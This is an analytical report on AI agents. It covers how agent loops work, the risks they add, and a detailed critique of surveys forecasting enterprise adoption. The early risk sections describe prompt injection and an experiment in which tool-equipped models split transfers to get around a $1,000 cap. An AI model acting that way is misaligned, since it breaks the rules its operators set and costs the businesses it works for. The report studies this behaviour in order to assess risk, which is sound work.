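# AI agents within two years: how far to trust the adoption surveys, and what risks the rollout brings

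## What an AI agent is and which risks are in question

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools. These tools let it search a database, run code, send an email or make a payment. In the consulting firm Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 74% of the business leaders surveyed expected their companies to make at least moderate use of agents within two years. If that forecast is roughly right, agents will take over a good deal of ordinary office work, and the harm they can do will become more widespread.

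### The agent loop

A chat assistant is a language model that answers in text and leaves every action to the person reading. An agent may use exactly the same model. The difference lies in the software around the model, which carries out the model's requests and feeds back what happened. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, the yearly survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". The steps form a loop:

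1. A person, or another program, gives the agent a goal.
2. The model writes a plan, or simply picks a first step.
3. The model issues a tool call, which is a request that other software carries out.
4. The software adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model chooses another step in the light of that result, and the loop returns to step 3 until the model judges the goal reached, runs into a limit or asks a person for help.

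In step 4 the result reaches the model as text in its prompt, like everything else it reads. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) points out that agents generally take that text as fact. The agent then bases its next decision on it.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. An employee pastes the message into a chat assistant and asks what to do. The assistant replies that damaged goods qualify for a refund and drafts an apology. The employee then opens the order system, finds the order, enters the amount, issues the refund and sends the email. If the assistant wrote $600 by mistake, the employee has a fair chance of noticing before any money moves.

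With an agent, the employee hands over the complaint and the goal of settling it. The model's first tool call retrieves the order record, and the second retrieves the shop's refund policy. These two calls only read information. The third call uses the payment system to send $60 from the shop's account. Further calls mark the order as refunded and email the customer.

When the agent calls the payment system, it acts in place of the employee. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* makes the same distinction between data tools, which fetch information, and action tools, which change records or send messages. Before the payment, a mistake about the policy exists only in the model's working text, but afterwards the shop has to ask a customer to give money back. The shop can require the employee to approve the payment first, but the employee is then checking an action the agent has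 prepared, and the protection depends on how well they check it.

### What the loop adds to the risk

The loop makes an agent riskier than a chat assistant in four ways. The agent can act, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read it. It works in long chains of steps, so an early error can carry through everything that follows, and steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to harm, a danger that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) stresses. It reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, so an attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. People also review less of what it does, so a harmful action that the model takes in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it can go further before someone stops it.

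There is some direct evidence that giving a model tools changes how it behaves. Yu and colleagues gave two models the same requests and rules in a simulated bank, once as a chatbot and once with a working transfer tool. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. In one example, the chatbot refused to transfer $2,000 because it exceeded the cap. Given the same prompt and the transfer tool, the model made two transfers of $1,000.

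In the experiment, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules in its text answers. When given tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. The other model, Mistral 7B, committed no violations on plain requests but did so on 76% of the relabelled ones.

The tests covered two older models on one artificial task, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the agents on sale in late 2026. The contrast between text and tool use is also less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. When a request pleaded an emergency, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in text 18% of the time, the same rate at which it broke the rules with tools. It still seems safe to conclude that a model's good answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do when connected to a payment system.

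### Degrees of autonomy and stages of use

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person reviews or approves its work, and it comes in degrees. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation follow the same pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the broken lamp.

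| User's role | Who does what | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work; the agent helps on request | The employee handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over | The agent checks the policy and drafts the email; the employee pays |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge or preferences | The agent asks whether to offer a replacement first, then pays |
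| Approver | The agent turns to the user only in risky cases set out beforehand | The agent pays sums under $100 and asks about larger ones |
| Observer | The agent works alone; the user can only monitor it | The employee sees the refund in a log |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. So we can't tell from improvements in models alone how much freedom companies are giving them. Many companies have given their agents little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of the deployed agents surveyed in 2025 ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

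The word "agent" does not specify how autonomous a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, one of which reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, but the paper also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Two people answering the same survey question may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

Adoption surveys mostly ask about the stage of use, which is how far an organisation has got with agents. The usual stages are experimenting, piloting (a limited trial) and scaling (spreading agents through regular work). Surveys define the last stage differently. Tinkoff and colleagues counted a company as scaling if it was doing so in at least one business function. By that definition, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said theirs was scaling, compared with 22% from smaller companies. A Deloitte survey of 501 US business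 leaders, reported in News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), defined the top stage as full production with many agents working together. Only 15% had reached it, while 42% were testing a few agents and 43% were expanding their use.

A company's stage of use does not determine how much autonomy its agents have. A small firm that lets one agent manage its servers overnight is still running a pilot, but it may well be taking a larger risk than a bank that has scaled to 50,000 employees with an agent that acts only on command.

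### When the chat assistant is the more dangerous of the two

AI systems can do plenty of harm through text alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists legal briefs that cited nonexistent precedents, a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that an AI system had made up, and a test in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such errors can do harm without a tool call if a reader believes the text, and people often do because they tend to trust confident-sounding output without much scrutiny. *Defining AI Agents* counts over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy.

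An agent can be much safer than that. Feng and colleagues describe one whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day without supervision, and so have high autonomy, but it can do very little. The refund agent can be nearly as safe. If the payment system blocks any refund above $100, pays only to the card used for the purchase and stops after 50 refunds a day, the shop cannot lose more than $5,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model does. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a general chat assistant that answers questions about medicine, law and money for people who act on whatever it tells them. Security engineers call granting only the access a job requires "least privilege". It is the first of ten principles in the companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute.

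This seems right, so the label "agent" is a poor measure of risk without a list of the agent's tools and permissions. The argument supports only narrow agents, though, and agents are hard to keep narrow. An agent that can do more is worth more to the company that runs it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that companies will come under pressure to relax limits on permissions and access where those limits add delay or expense. Permissions that look narrow individually can also be broad in combination. Reading customer files or sending email is fairly harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can leak the files.

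### Intermediate risks

Intermediate risks are the harms that agents can cause as they spread through ordinary work. They fall between two better-known kinds of harm. One is wrong or harmful text, which does damage only when a person believes it or acts on it. The other is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

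Intermediate risks include an agent paying the wrong account, wiping a database while tidying up, sending customer records to an attacker, helping a criminal commit fraud, or breaking a rule that stood in the way of its task. "Intermediate" describes the kind of harm, not its size. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them at reasonable cost, and a single one could ruin a small firm. But people can still switch the agent off, find out what happened and change how it works, which they would no longer be able to do after a permanent loss of control.

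The upper boundary, between ordinary accidents and loss of control, is blurred. The same report names three features of an agent's surroundings that bear on loss of control: how critical the systems it touches are, what access it has to the outside world, and which actions it may take. A shop or a bank settles all three whenever it sets up an agent, and they also determine how bad an ordinary accident can get. The report's experts judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Agents have become more capable since, so that judgement may no longer hold.

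This in-between period may be short. Agents might soon become reliable enough that accidents are rare, or far more capable systems might bring dangers serious enough to make these a lesser concern. Even a short period would matter, because the harms have already begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes mounting incidents with agents and safety practices that are still immature. If most large companies do adopt agents within two years, they will all be learning from their mistakes at the same time. Some of those mistakes will be the same, since agents that share an underlying model can fail in the same way. There is still little evidence of such shared failures in real deployments.

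The choices companies make now may also outlast the models they were made for. A company that gives an agent access to its payment system or cloud servers can later switch the agent to a stronger model without changing its permissions. The stronger model then has the access that the company thought safe for the weaker one.

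## What the surveys asked

The 74% in Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* is a survey forecast: the firm added up what leaders expected of their own companies. Its worth depends on who those leaders were and which answers they could choose. The same goes for every forecast of this kind, and six checks catch most of the problems:

1. Who answered? Companies that already use AI can't stand for all companies.
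2. How did the survey define an agent? Without a definition, each respondent supplies their own.
3. What was the exact question? Using agents, planning to deploy them and planning to expand them are different things, and headline writers often swap them.
4. What answers could people choose from, and where on that scale does the headline draw its line?
5. When did people answer? The two years run from that date, whenever the report came out.
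6. What does the sponsor sell?

The sample comes first because careful wording can't rescue a survey of the wrong people.

### Deloitte's 74%

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, from directors to board members, including 1,200 in the United States. Half of the respondents worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. All of them influenced or made decisions about AI, or managed AI projects. Every organisation had at least one AI system in daily use, so the survey excluded large firms with no working AI, which any count of large organisations should include. The methodology page describes the sample as organisations "on the leading edge of AI", but the headlines refer simply to companies.

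With this many answers, chance alone would move a figure of 74% by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. That margin assumes a random sample of the companies we care about. It excludes the bias from selecting companies that already use AI, which would remain even if the survey covered ten times as many of them.

The definition of an agent is loose. Deloitte's text describes agents in much the usual way, but the published question comes with no definition. In the US AI Pulse Survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, about half the leaders reported using agentic AI. EY itself wrote that they did so "perhaps dubiously", because the term had come to cover almost everything.

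The kind of agent a survey asks about can change the result greatly. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) found that 75% of the IT application leaders it surveyed were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. The second figure is lower even though it also includes leaders who were only considering such agents.

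Deloitte asked, "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" Respondents answered for the present and for two years ahead, on a five-point scale.

| Extent of use | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 5% |
| Minimal | 52% | 21% |
| Moderate | 20% | 46% |
| Extensive | 2% | 23% |
| Fully integrated | 1% | 5% |

The headline depends on which rows we add together.

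| What counts as use | Today | In two years | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| At least moderate use | 23% | 74% | 51 points |
| Extensive use or more | 3% | 28% | 25 points |

All three versions are correct. The top row shows that most of these companies already have the technology, while the bottom row shows that hardly any rely on it and most still won't in two years. Deloitte used the middle row, which gives by far the largest rise. That choice is defensible, since "any use" counts a company with a single small trial, but another row would have produced a very different headline.

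The change in the same table looks less dramatic as an average. If we number the answers from 0 for "not at all" to 4 for "fully integrated", the average rises from 1.02 to 2.02. On average, respondents expected their organisation to move up about one step, roughly from minimal to moderate use. This is only a rough summary, because the steps may not be equal in size.

The meaning of "moderate" is also unclear. One leader might choose it to describe a single busy customer-service agent, and another to describe agents in a third of all departments. The meaning may also change over time. Use that seemed extensive in 2025 could seem minimal in 2027, so a repeat of the survey might fall short of 74% even if companies had done everything their leaders imagined.

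Mixed cut-offs can distort comparisons within a single report. Deloitte also asked about physical AI, meaning robots, drones and other machines under AI control, and concluded that its expected adoption was notably slower than that of agents. It cited the rise from 23% to 74% for agents, but the physical AI figures, 58% today and 80% in two years, count any use. Counting any use, agents go from 75% to 95%, a rise of 20 points against 22 for physical AI. Agents do lead on heavier use, with 28% of respondents expecting at least extensive use in two years, compared with 18% for physical AI.

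### How the 74% changed in the retelling

The wording first changed in Deloitte's own report, whose overview says that 74% of companies "plan to deploy agentic AI within two years". The survey question was about extent of use and did not mention plans or deployment. Three-quarters of the respondents' organisations were already using agents to some degree, so most were past a first deployment. A plan also suggests a decision and a budget, while an expectation may be only a guess about where the company is heading. A reader of the headline might also conclude that one company in four intends to do without agents, but that share is 5% in the table.

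Allwork.Space's *74% of Companies Expect AI Agents to Be a Part of Operations* (2026) omits the qualifier "at least moderate" from its headline but includes it in the article. If being "a part of operations" means any use, the figure should be 95%.

Leaders answered the survey in August and September 2025, so their two-year forecast runs to August and September 2027. Deloitte published the results in January 2026, and the Allwork.Space article appeared that April, so counting two years from either publication would wrongly put the end in 2028. As of early December 2026, the forecast has about nine months left. It may be too low, because the respondents were judging agents by the models of mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

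Deloitte, the survey's sponsor, is a consulting firm, and its report ends with advice on scaling up AI, which companies hire consultants to do. Deloitte benefits if readers believe that agents are arriving fast and most companies are unready. The report does give that impression, though it may also be true. The commercial interest is easier to see in the choice of headline than in the data. Deloitte printed the question and all ten percentages, so anyone can redo the sums.

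### The August 2026 survey

Deloitte surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June 2026 and published the results in August. All the respondents were directly involved in their organisation's work on agents, and their organisations had to be at least piloting agents to take part. Of these organisations, 15% had reached full production with many agents. The share of all US companies must be lower, because the survey excluded those without agents.

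The two surveys cannot be read as a trend. The first found 3% with extensive use or more in 2025, and the second found 15% at scale in 2026, but the second covered one country, excluded companies without agents and used a different scale.

Respondents also described what they expected within two years and within four, which takes the forecast to 2030.

| What leaders expected | Within two years | Within four years |
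|---|---|---|
| At least half of business processes redesigned or rebuilt around agents | 31% | 74% |
| Agents coordinating across business functions | 25% | 58% |
| Blurred boundaries between business functions | 35% | 67% |

The 74% in this survey matches the January figure only by coincidence. It refers to a much deeper change over twice the time. Only 31% expected that change by 2028, although every company in the sample already had agents. The two surveys are consistent if companies mostly add agents to existing processes, an approach that Deloitte calls layering and found to be common. In that case, companies could reach "at least moderate use" by 2027 while their offices work much as they do now.

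Much of the expected change falls in the third and fourth years. That may be realistic, because rebuilding a process is slow, but respondents can also easily promise change for 2030 because few people will remember their answers by then.

Deloitte itself worded the result inconsistently. In the body of the August report, the 74% expect "at least half" of their processes to be rebuilt, but a summary list in the same report uses "nearly half". Deloitte's press release, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), also uses "nearly half" for the four-year figure, but "the majority" for the two-year figure. A company that expects about half of its processes to be rebuilt could answer yes to one wording and no to another.

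The most serious change concerns human oversight. In the survey, 61% expected most of their agents to be "largely autonomous, with humans serving primarily in an oversight role" within four years. In a separate result, 61% expected agents to power most of their processes. News Anyway combined the two, reporting that 61% of leaders expected agents to run most processes by 2030 with "little to no human involvement".

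The press version has two errors. First, oversight is a form of involvement, and it may be the form that matters most for judging risk. A person who approves every large payment and one who glances at a log once a week are both overseeing an agent, but only the first can stop a bad payment before it goes out. The original wording covers both arrangements, while the press version describes little more than the weekly glance. The second error is merging the two items as if the same people had given both answers. With 61% on each item, the share who expected both could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. CIO Dive, a trade publication covering the same survey, kept the oversight wording intact.

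News Anyway also reported that 36% of leaders considered their strategy ready for agents, but Deloitte's press release gives 52%. The 52% includes everyone who answered "prepared" or "highly prepared". The 36% appears to include only "prepared", which would leave out the companies that felt most ready. The figures for business processes support this explanation, because Deloitte's 16% prepared and 5% highly prepared add up to the 21% in the release.

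### When the seller surveys the buyers

CrewAI's *The state of agentic AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 100% of the enterprises surveyed planned to expand their use of agents during the year. CrewAI, which sells a platform for building and managing agents, surveyed 500 senior executives at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue and at least 5,000 employees, the kind of customers such a business wants. Some may already have been customers, since the company's press release on the survey, *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), states that 60% of the 500 largest US companies use its platform.

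The 100% figure in CrewAI's *2026 State of Agentic AI Survey Report* (2026) means only that no respondent reported zero plans to expand. A company that intended to add one more agent would count the same as one that meant to automate a whole department. The average expected expansion was 33%, and 22% of organisations planned to grow their use by more than half. The 33% could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Respondents had automated 31% of their workflows on average, so a relative increase of 33% would bring them to about 41%, while a rise of 33 percentage points would bring them to 64%.

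Two other figures in the announcement are hard to reconcile. It reports that 65% of enterprises were using agents and that 81% had fully adopted them or were actively scaling them. The second figure would be expected to be no larger than the first, since a company that has adopted or is scaling agents is presumably using them. If the 81% refers only to companies already using agents, it amounts to 53% of the sample, but the announcement does not include the wording of either question.

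A unanimous result should itself raise doubts. If CrewAI had drawn 500 large organisations at random and found that all of them planned to expand, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 170 such organisations had no plans to do so. That is hard to believe, because even among Deloitte's respondents, whose organisations all used AI daily, 5% expected to have no agents two years later. More likely, the sample over-represented enthusiasts, the question made it awkward to answer "no", or both.

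CrewAI then uses the findings to list what enterprises need: tools for both programmers and other staff, central management, access controls and audits. Its description of its own product contains nearly the same list. None of this shows that anyone invented the answers, but it does mean that the 100% figure is almost useless for estimating how many organisations will use agents, or how much.

Commercial sponsors can be more candid than this. The software company Box hired the polling firm Harris to survey 1,640 IT professionals in the spring of 2026. Box's *Agentic AI is here* (2026) cautions in its methodology note that the results are unweighted and represent only the people who completed the survey. A similar caution would apply to most surveys in this field.

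### Other questions, other forecasts

In its yearly survey, Gartner asks chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives whether they have deployed agents or plan to, rather than how much they use them. Of the 2,501 respondents in May and June 2025, 64% planned to deploy agents within the next 24 months (Gartner, 2025). According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, 17% had already done so. The two groups don't seem to overlap, so 81% would have deployed agents by mid-2027 if all those plans were carried out.

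The newest edition of Gartner's survey had more than 2,000 respondents, according to its *2027 CIO Agenda Preview*. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027*, published in August 2026, reports that 37% had deployed agents and another 34% planned to within 12 months. If every plan holds, 71% will have agents by about the summer of 2027.

That is very close to Deloitte's 74% for the same summer, and the agreement may be real. In mid-2025, Gartner's 17% with agents deployed was not far below the 23% in Deloitte's survey with at least moderate use, though it was far below the 75% with any use. Technology executives therefore seem to mean fairly substantial use by "deployed". If so, the two surveys roughly agree on both use at the time and expected use. This is some reassurance that Deloitte's result at the middle cut-off was not a fluke. The support is weaker than two independent measurements would provide,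 because both firms relied on leaders' accounts of their own intentions, and the same optimism could inflate both results.

Gartner (2026) put a different question to 469 CEOs and other senior executives over three quarters ending in late 2025. Their answers were bolder, with 27% expecting their organisations to operate primarily without human intervention by the end of 2028. This is hard to take literally, since Gartner's own analysts wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses. The executives may have had a looser idea of automation in mind, which would be the definition problem again.

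For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), economists working with central banks surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They aimed for samples that represent each country's businesses, including small ones. They found that 69% of firms used some form of AI and that 75% expected to do so within the next three years.

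Agents are one kind of AI, so the share of firms using agents can't exceed the share using AI. Yet 95% of Deloitte's respondents expected to use agents within two years, while only 75% of ordinary firms expected to use any AI within three. Deloitte's forecast therefore can't describe businesses in general. It might still describe large ones, since Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to use AI. But it is a mistake to apply the 74% to "companies" without saying which ones.

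### Do people who run AI projects overstate their plans?

There are good reasons to think these two-year forecasts are too optimistic. People who lead AI projects usually depend on them for budget and standing, so predicting that a project will stay small is close to arguing against their own job. They also face no penalty for a wrong forecast, since nobody checks it two years later. Their plans depend on people they don't control, such as the finance director who must pay for the project and the security team that must approve it. In Deloitte's August survey, 72% of leaders named the lack of unified, accessible data as an obstacle to scaling agents, 70% named an inability to trust and govern them, and 67% named the cost and complexity of integration. Respondents know about these obstacles, but it is less clear that they allow for them when they predict where they will be in two years.

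Some respondents may not even be executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of the participants in paid online surveys of narrowly defined groups were impostors. Their US panel avoids this problem by not paying participants and by having staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify their identities. Deloitte's methodology notes list respondents' countries and seniority but do not explain how the firm recruited them or confirmed their identities, so readers cannot rule out impostors in its sample.

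Yotzov and colleagues make a good case that senior executives know more about their companies' plans than anyone else. Nobody can predict how AI will spread through the whole economy, they argue, but executives are likely to have informed views about their own part of it, so it makes sense to ask many of them and combine the answers. As evidence, they report that executives in their panels forecast their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, and the forecasts closely tracked the actual results.

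This is a good reason to ask executives, but only a partial reason to trust their forecasts about agents. Firms count their sales and staff constantly, and managers find out every year how far off their forecasts were. Few firms have a comparable record of how much they use agents, and the agent forecasts look two years ahead instead of one. Executives have no record of accuracy on AI either. In the same surveys, 89% reported that AI had made no difference to productivity over the past three years, yet on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. They may be right, but their accuracy in forecasting sales is not enough to show that.

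The results also depend on which insiders answer. Yotzov and colleagues asked US executives and employees the same questions about jobs. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while the employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives in these surveys also expected AI use to rise by only six points. That sample was open to any firm, and the executives were not chosen for working on AI. Much of the enthusiasm in the industry surveys may therefore come from who gets into the sample.

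Besides overstating adoption, insiders can miss agents they already have. Respondents to Gartner's newest CIO survey estimated that 15% of their organisations' technology was developed outside the central IT department, and 80% expected AI to increase the number of such systems by 2030. One AI leader interviewed for Deloitte's January report discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools it was running. An executive in that position could easily promise too many agents for 2027 while undercounting those already in use.

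## How many organisations use agents now

To judge a forecast of growth, we need to know the starting level. In Deloitte's survey, 23% of leaders reported at least moderate use of agents in the late summer of 2025, and 74% expected to be at that level two years later. Comparing a newer figure with this forecast is useful only if it covers the same kind of company and the same level of use. Published figures for 2026 range from 22% to nearly 90%, mainly because they cover different companies and stages of use.

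### Trials and regular use at large companies

In McKinsey's yearly survey, Tinkoff and colleagues separate trials of agents from regular use. They surveyed 1,719 people, from individual contributors to chief executives, between 4 May and 8 June 2026. To count as an agent, a system must "act in the real world", which excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

| Stage of use | Over $1 billion revenue, 2025 | Over $1 billion revenue, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
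|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use of agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The share of large companies scaling up their use of agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, while the share without agents fell by only 3. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents out. Agent use among smaller companies hardly changed.

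Few companies are scaling agents in any one business function. Across companies of all sizes, IT had the highest share at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. The shares for all eleven functions add up to 84%. Since about 29% of respondents reported scaling agents somewhere, those companies were doing so in about three functions on average. Technology companies are well ahead in software engineering, where 31% are scaling agents.

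So the 40% is the share of large companies where at least one department has moved beyond a trial of agents. It doesn't measure how much of the work agents do at those companies.

### A series that jumps

Every quarter, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, so its series should be the best record of how fast agents are spreading. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) covers the first three quarters in the table, and later editions cover the rest.

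| Quarter | Deployed | Piloting | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | 65% | 25% |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 57% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 55% | 2% |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 62% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 35% | 10% |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | – | – |

The drop at the end of 2025 is odd for a technology whose use was expected to rise quickly. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) attributes it partly to leaders adopting "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". KPMG added that the 26% did not match what it saw among leading companies, which it described as preparing to scale.

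Before weighing that explanation, we should check whether the drop could be due to chance. KPMG reported 130 respondents for the fourth quarter, and we will assume the third quarter had the same number. The standard error of a percentage is the typical gap between a random sample's result and the true figure. It equals the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of respondents.

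- Third quarter: √(0.42 × 0.58 / 130) = 4.3 points
- Fourth quarter: √(0.26 × 0.74 / 130) = 3.8 points
- Difference between the two: √(4.3² + 3.8²) = 5.8 points

The 16-point drop is about 2.8 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 170 tries.

The sample size is uncertain, because the data tables in the same release list 305 answers. One result also differs between the text (44%) and the tables (46%), so the tables may cover a larger group. With 305 respondents in each quarter, the drop would be 4.2 standard errors, and chance is unlikely to explain it at either sample size.

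The test doesn't identify the cause. It is plausible that leaders adopted a stricter definition of deployment, since the share piloting agents rose from 55% to 62% as the share deploying them fell. A leader who decided that last summer's "deployed agent" was only a trial would change their answer in that way. But the share deploying agents then doubled in a single quarter. If leaders had become stricter, either they relaxed again at once or large companies rolled out agents remarkably fast over one winter.

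A change in who answered KPMG's survey seems at least as likely. Other results in the survey also swing sharply. In the quarter when deployment fell, the share of companies where agents had already changed entry-level hiring rose from 18% to 64%. Nearly half of America's largest companies are very unlikely to have changed their hiring within three months.

Results for single industries are no steadier. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) puts deployment among asset managers and private equity firms at 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 24%. One quarter later it was 19%, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). With 100 respondents in each survey, the fall is 3.2 standard errors, so ordinary sampling error doesn't explain it either.

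The mix of industries in the sample matters because adoption varies widely between them. In the first quarter of 2026, 80% of technology companies had deployed agents, about twice the share among asset managers and private equity firms. If a fifth of the sample switched from asset management to technology, the overall figure would rise by about 8 points even if no more companies had deployed agents. KPMG also made its US survey part of a new global one that quarter, which is another reason not to read the rise from 26% to 54% as growth.

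Much of the movement in these figures comes from where companies draw the line between a pilot and a deployment. The combined share of companies piloting or deploying agents is much steadier, at 97% in the third quarter of 2025 and between 84% and 88% in the next three quarters. Company leaders disagree, or agree only briefly, on when a pilot has ended.

### What KPMG counted in 2026

KPMG's own publications confirm the 54% and 62% figures that news reports give for 2026, but both need explaining. In the March edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), the 54% combines 40% scaling or deploying agents, 9% orchestrating several agents and 6% developing multi-agent systems. Those add up to 55%, a difference KPMG attributes to rounding, and its next release uses 55% for the same quarter. The total was 53% in the second quarter, so growth had paused.

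KPMG's third-quarter figure of 62% probably excludes pilots. KPMG describes it in one place as companies "reporting deployment" and in another as companies "building, testing, or deploying" agents, which, read literally, would include pilots. But KPMG compares the 62% with the previous quarter's 53%, which excluded pilots. With pilots included, the previous quarter's figure would have been 88%.

The 62% figure seems to include some companies that are still building agents. The share developing or implementing multi-agent systems, which KPMG had counted as deployment in earlier quarters, jumped from 6% to 25%. If none of those companies had agents at work yet, only 37% would be left, so the share using agents is between 37% and 62%. Part of the 9-point rise may also be chance. It would be only 1.8 standard errors if the third-quarter sample was about as large as the second quarter's 204 leaders.

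KPMG's March press release describes deployment as growing from 12% in 2024 to 33% by the second quarter of 2024 and then to 54%. According to KPMG's earlier report, the first two figures are from 2025, and the first was 11%. The release also leaves out the 42% and the 26%. It therefore gives the impression of two years of steady growth, when the survey recorded a single year with a large fall in the middle.

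For a starting point, the average of the three quarters in 2026, which is 56%, is safer than the latest figure alone.

### How AI use can be both 18% and 78%

Surveys disagree even more about the use of AI in general, but they are larger and better documented, so the source of the gap is easier to see. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, compares surveys from the end of 2025. The share of firms using AI was about 18% in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey and 78% in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among executives.

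The 18% is firm-weighted, so every firm counts once. The 78% is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers. If nine shops have 10 employees each, one bank has 910, and only the bank uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 10%, but the employment-weighted rate is 91%, because 910 of the 1,000 workers are at the bank.

The real economy is nearly as lopsided. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and employ 27%. Since large firms also use AI more, weighting by employment raises the adoption rate.

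These differences in sampling and weighting explain some of the gap but can't explain most of it, although Allen considers them the most important reason. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, calculated both rates from the Census survey for almost the same months, and Allen gives both for the executive survey.

| Survey | Each firm counts once | Employment-weighted |
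|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% | 32% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 69% | 78% |

Reading across, weighting adds 14 points in the Census survey and 9 in the executive survey. Reading down the right-hand column, where both surveys use the same kind of weighting, leaves a gap of 46 points. (The 69% is also not a rate for all US firms, since larger firms are over-represented in that sample.)

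Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the questions and in who answered them. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them. A list like that reminds people of systems they might not have thought of as AI.

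Allen raises other possibilities. Respondents to the Census survey may count only substantial use, and 10% to 11% of them answered that they did not know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI. Non-response could also matter, since Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of only about 10% for the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions, though that was still about 117,000 businesses.

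The 78% figure is weighted by employment, so it means that 78% of workers have an employer that uses AI somewhere, possibly in a department they never deal with. In a third survey that Allen examined, 41% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for their own jobs, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Any count of companies with agents will likewise include companies where few workers rely on them.

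### The Census question changed twice

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A law firm that used AI only for its marketing could reasonably answer no. From 17 November the question covered AI "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate of AI use rose from just under 10% in September to 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording.

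When the two series are joined on a chart, AI use appears to nearly double in a couple of months, almost entirely because the wording changed. By Allen's figures, the new wording raised the rate by 159% for manufacturers but only 47% for professional services, probably because factories had been using AI more in their offices than on the production line.

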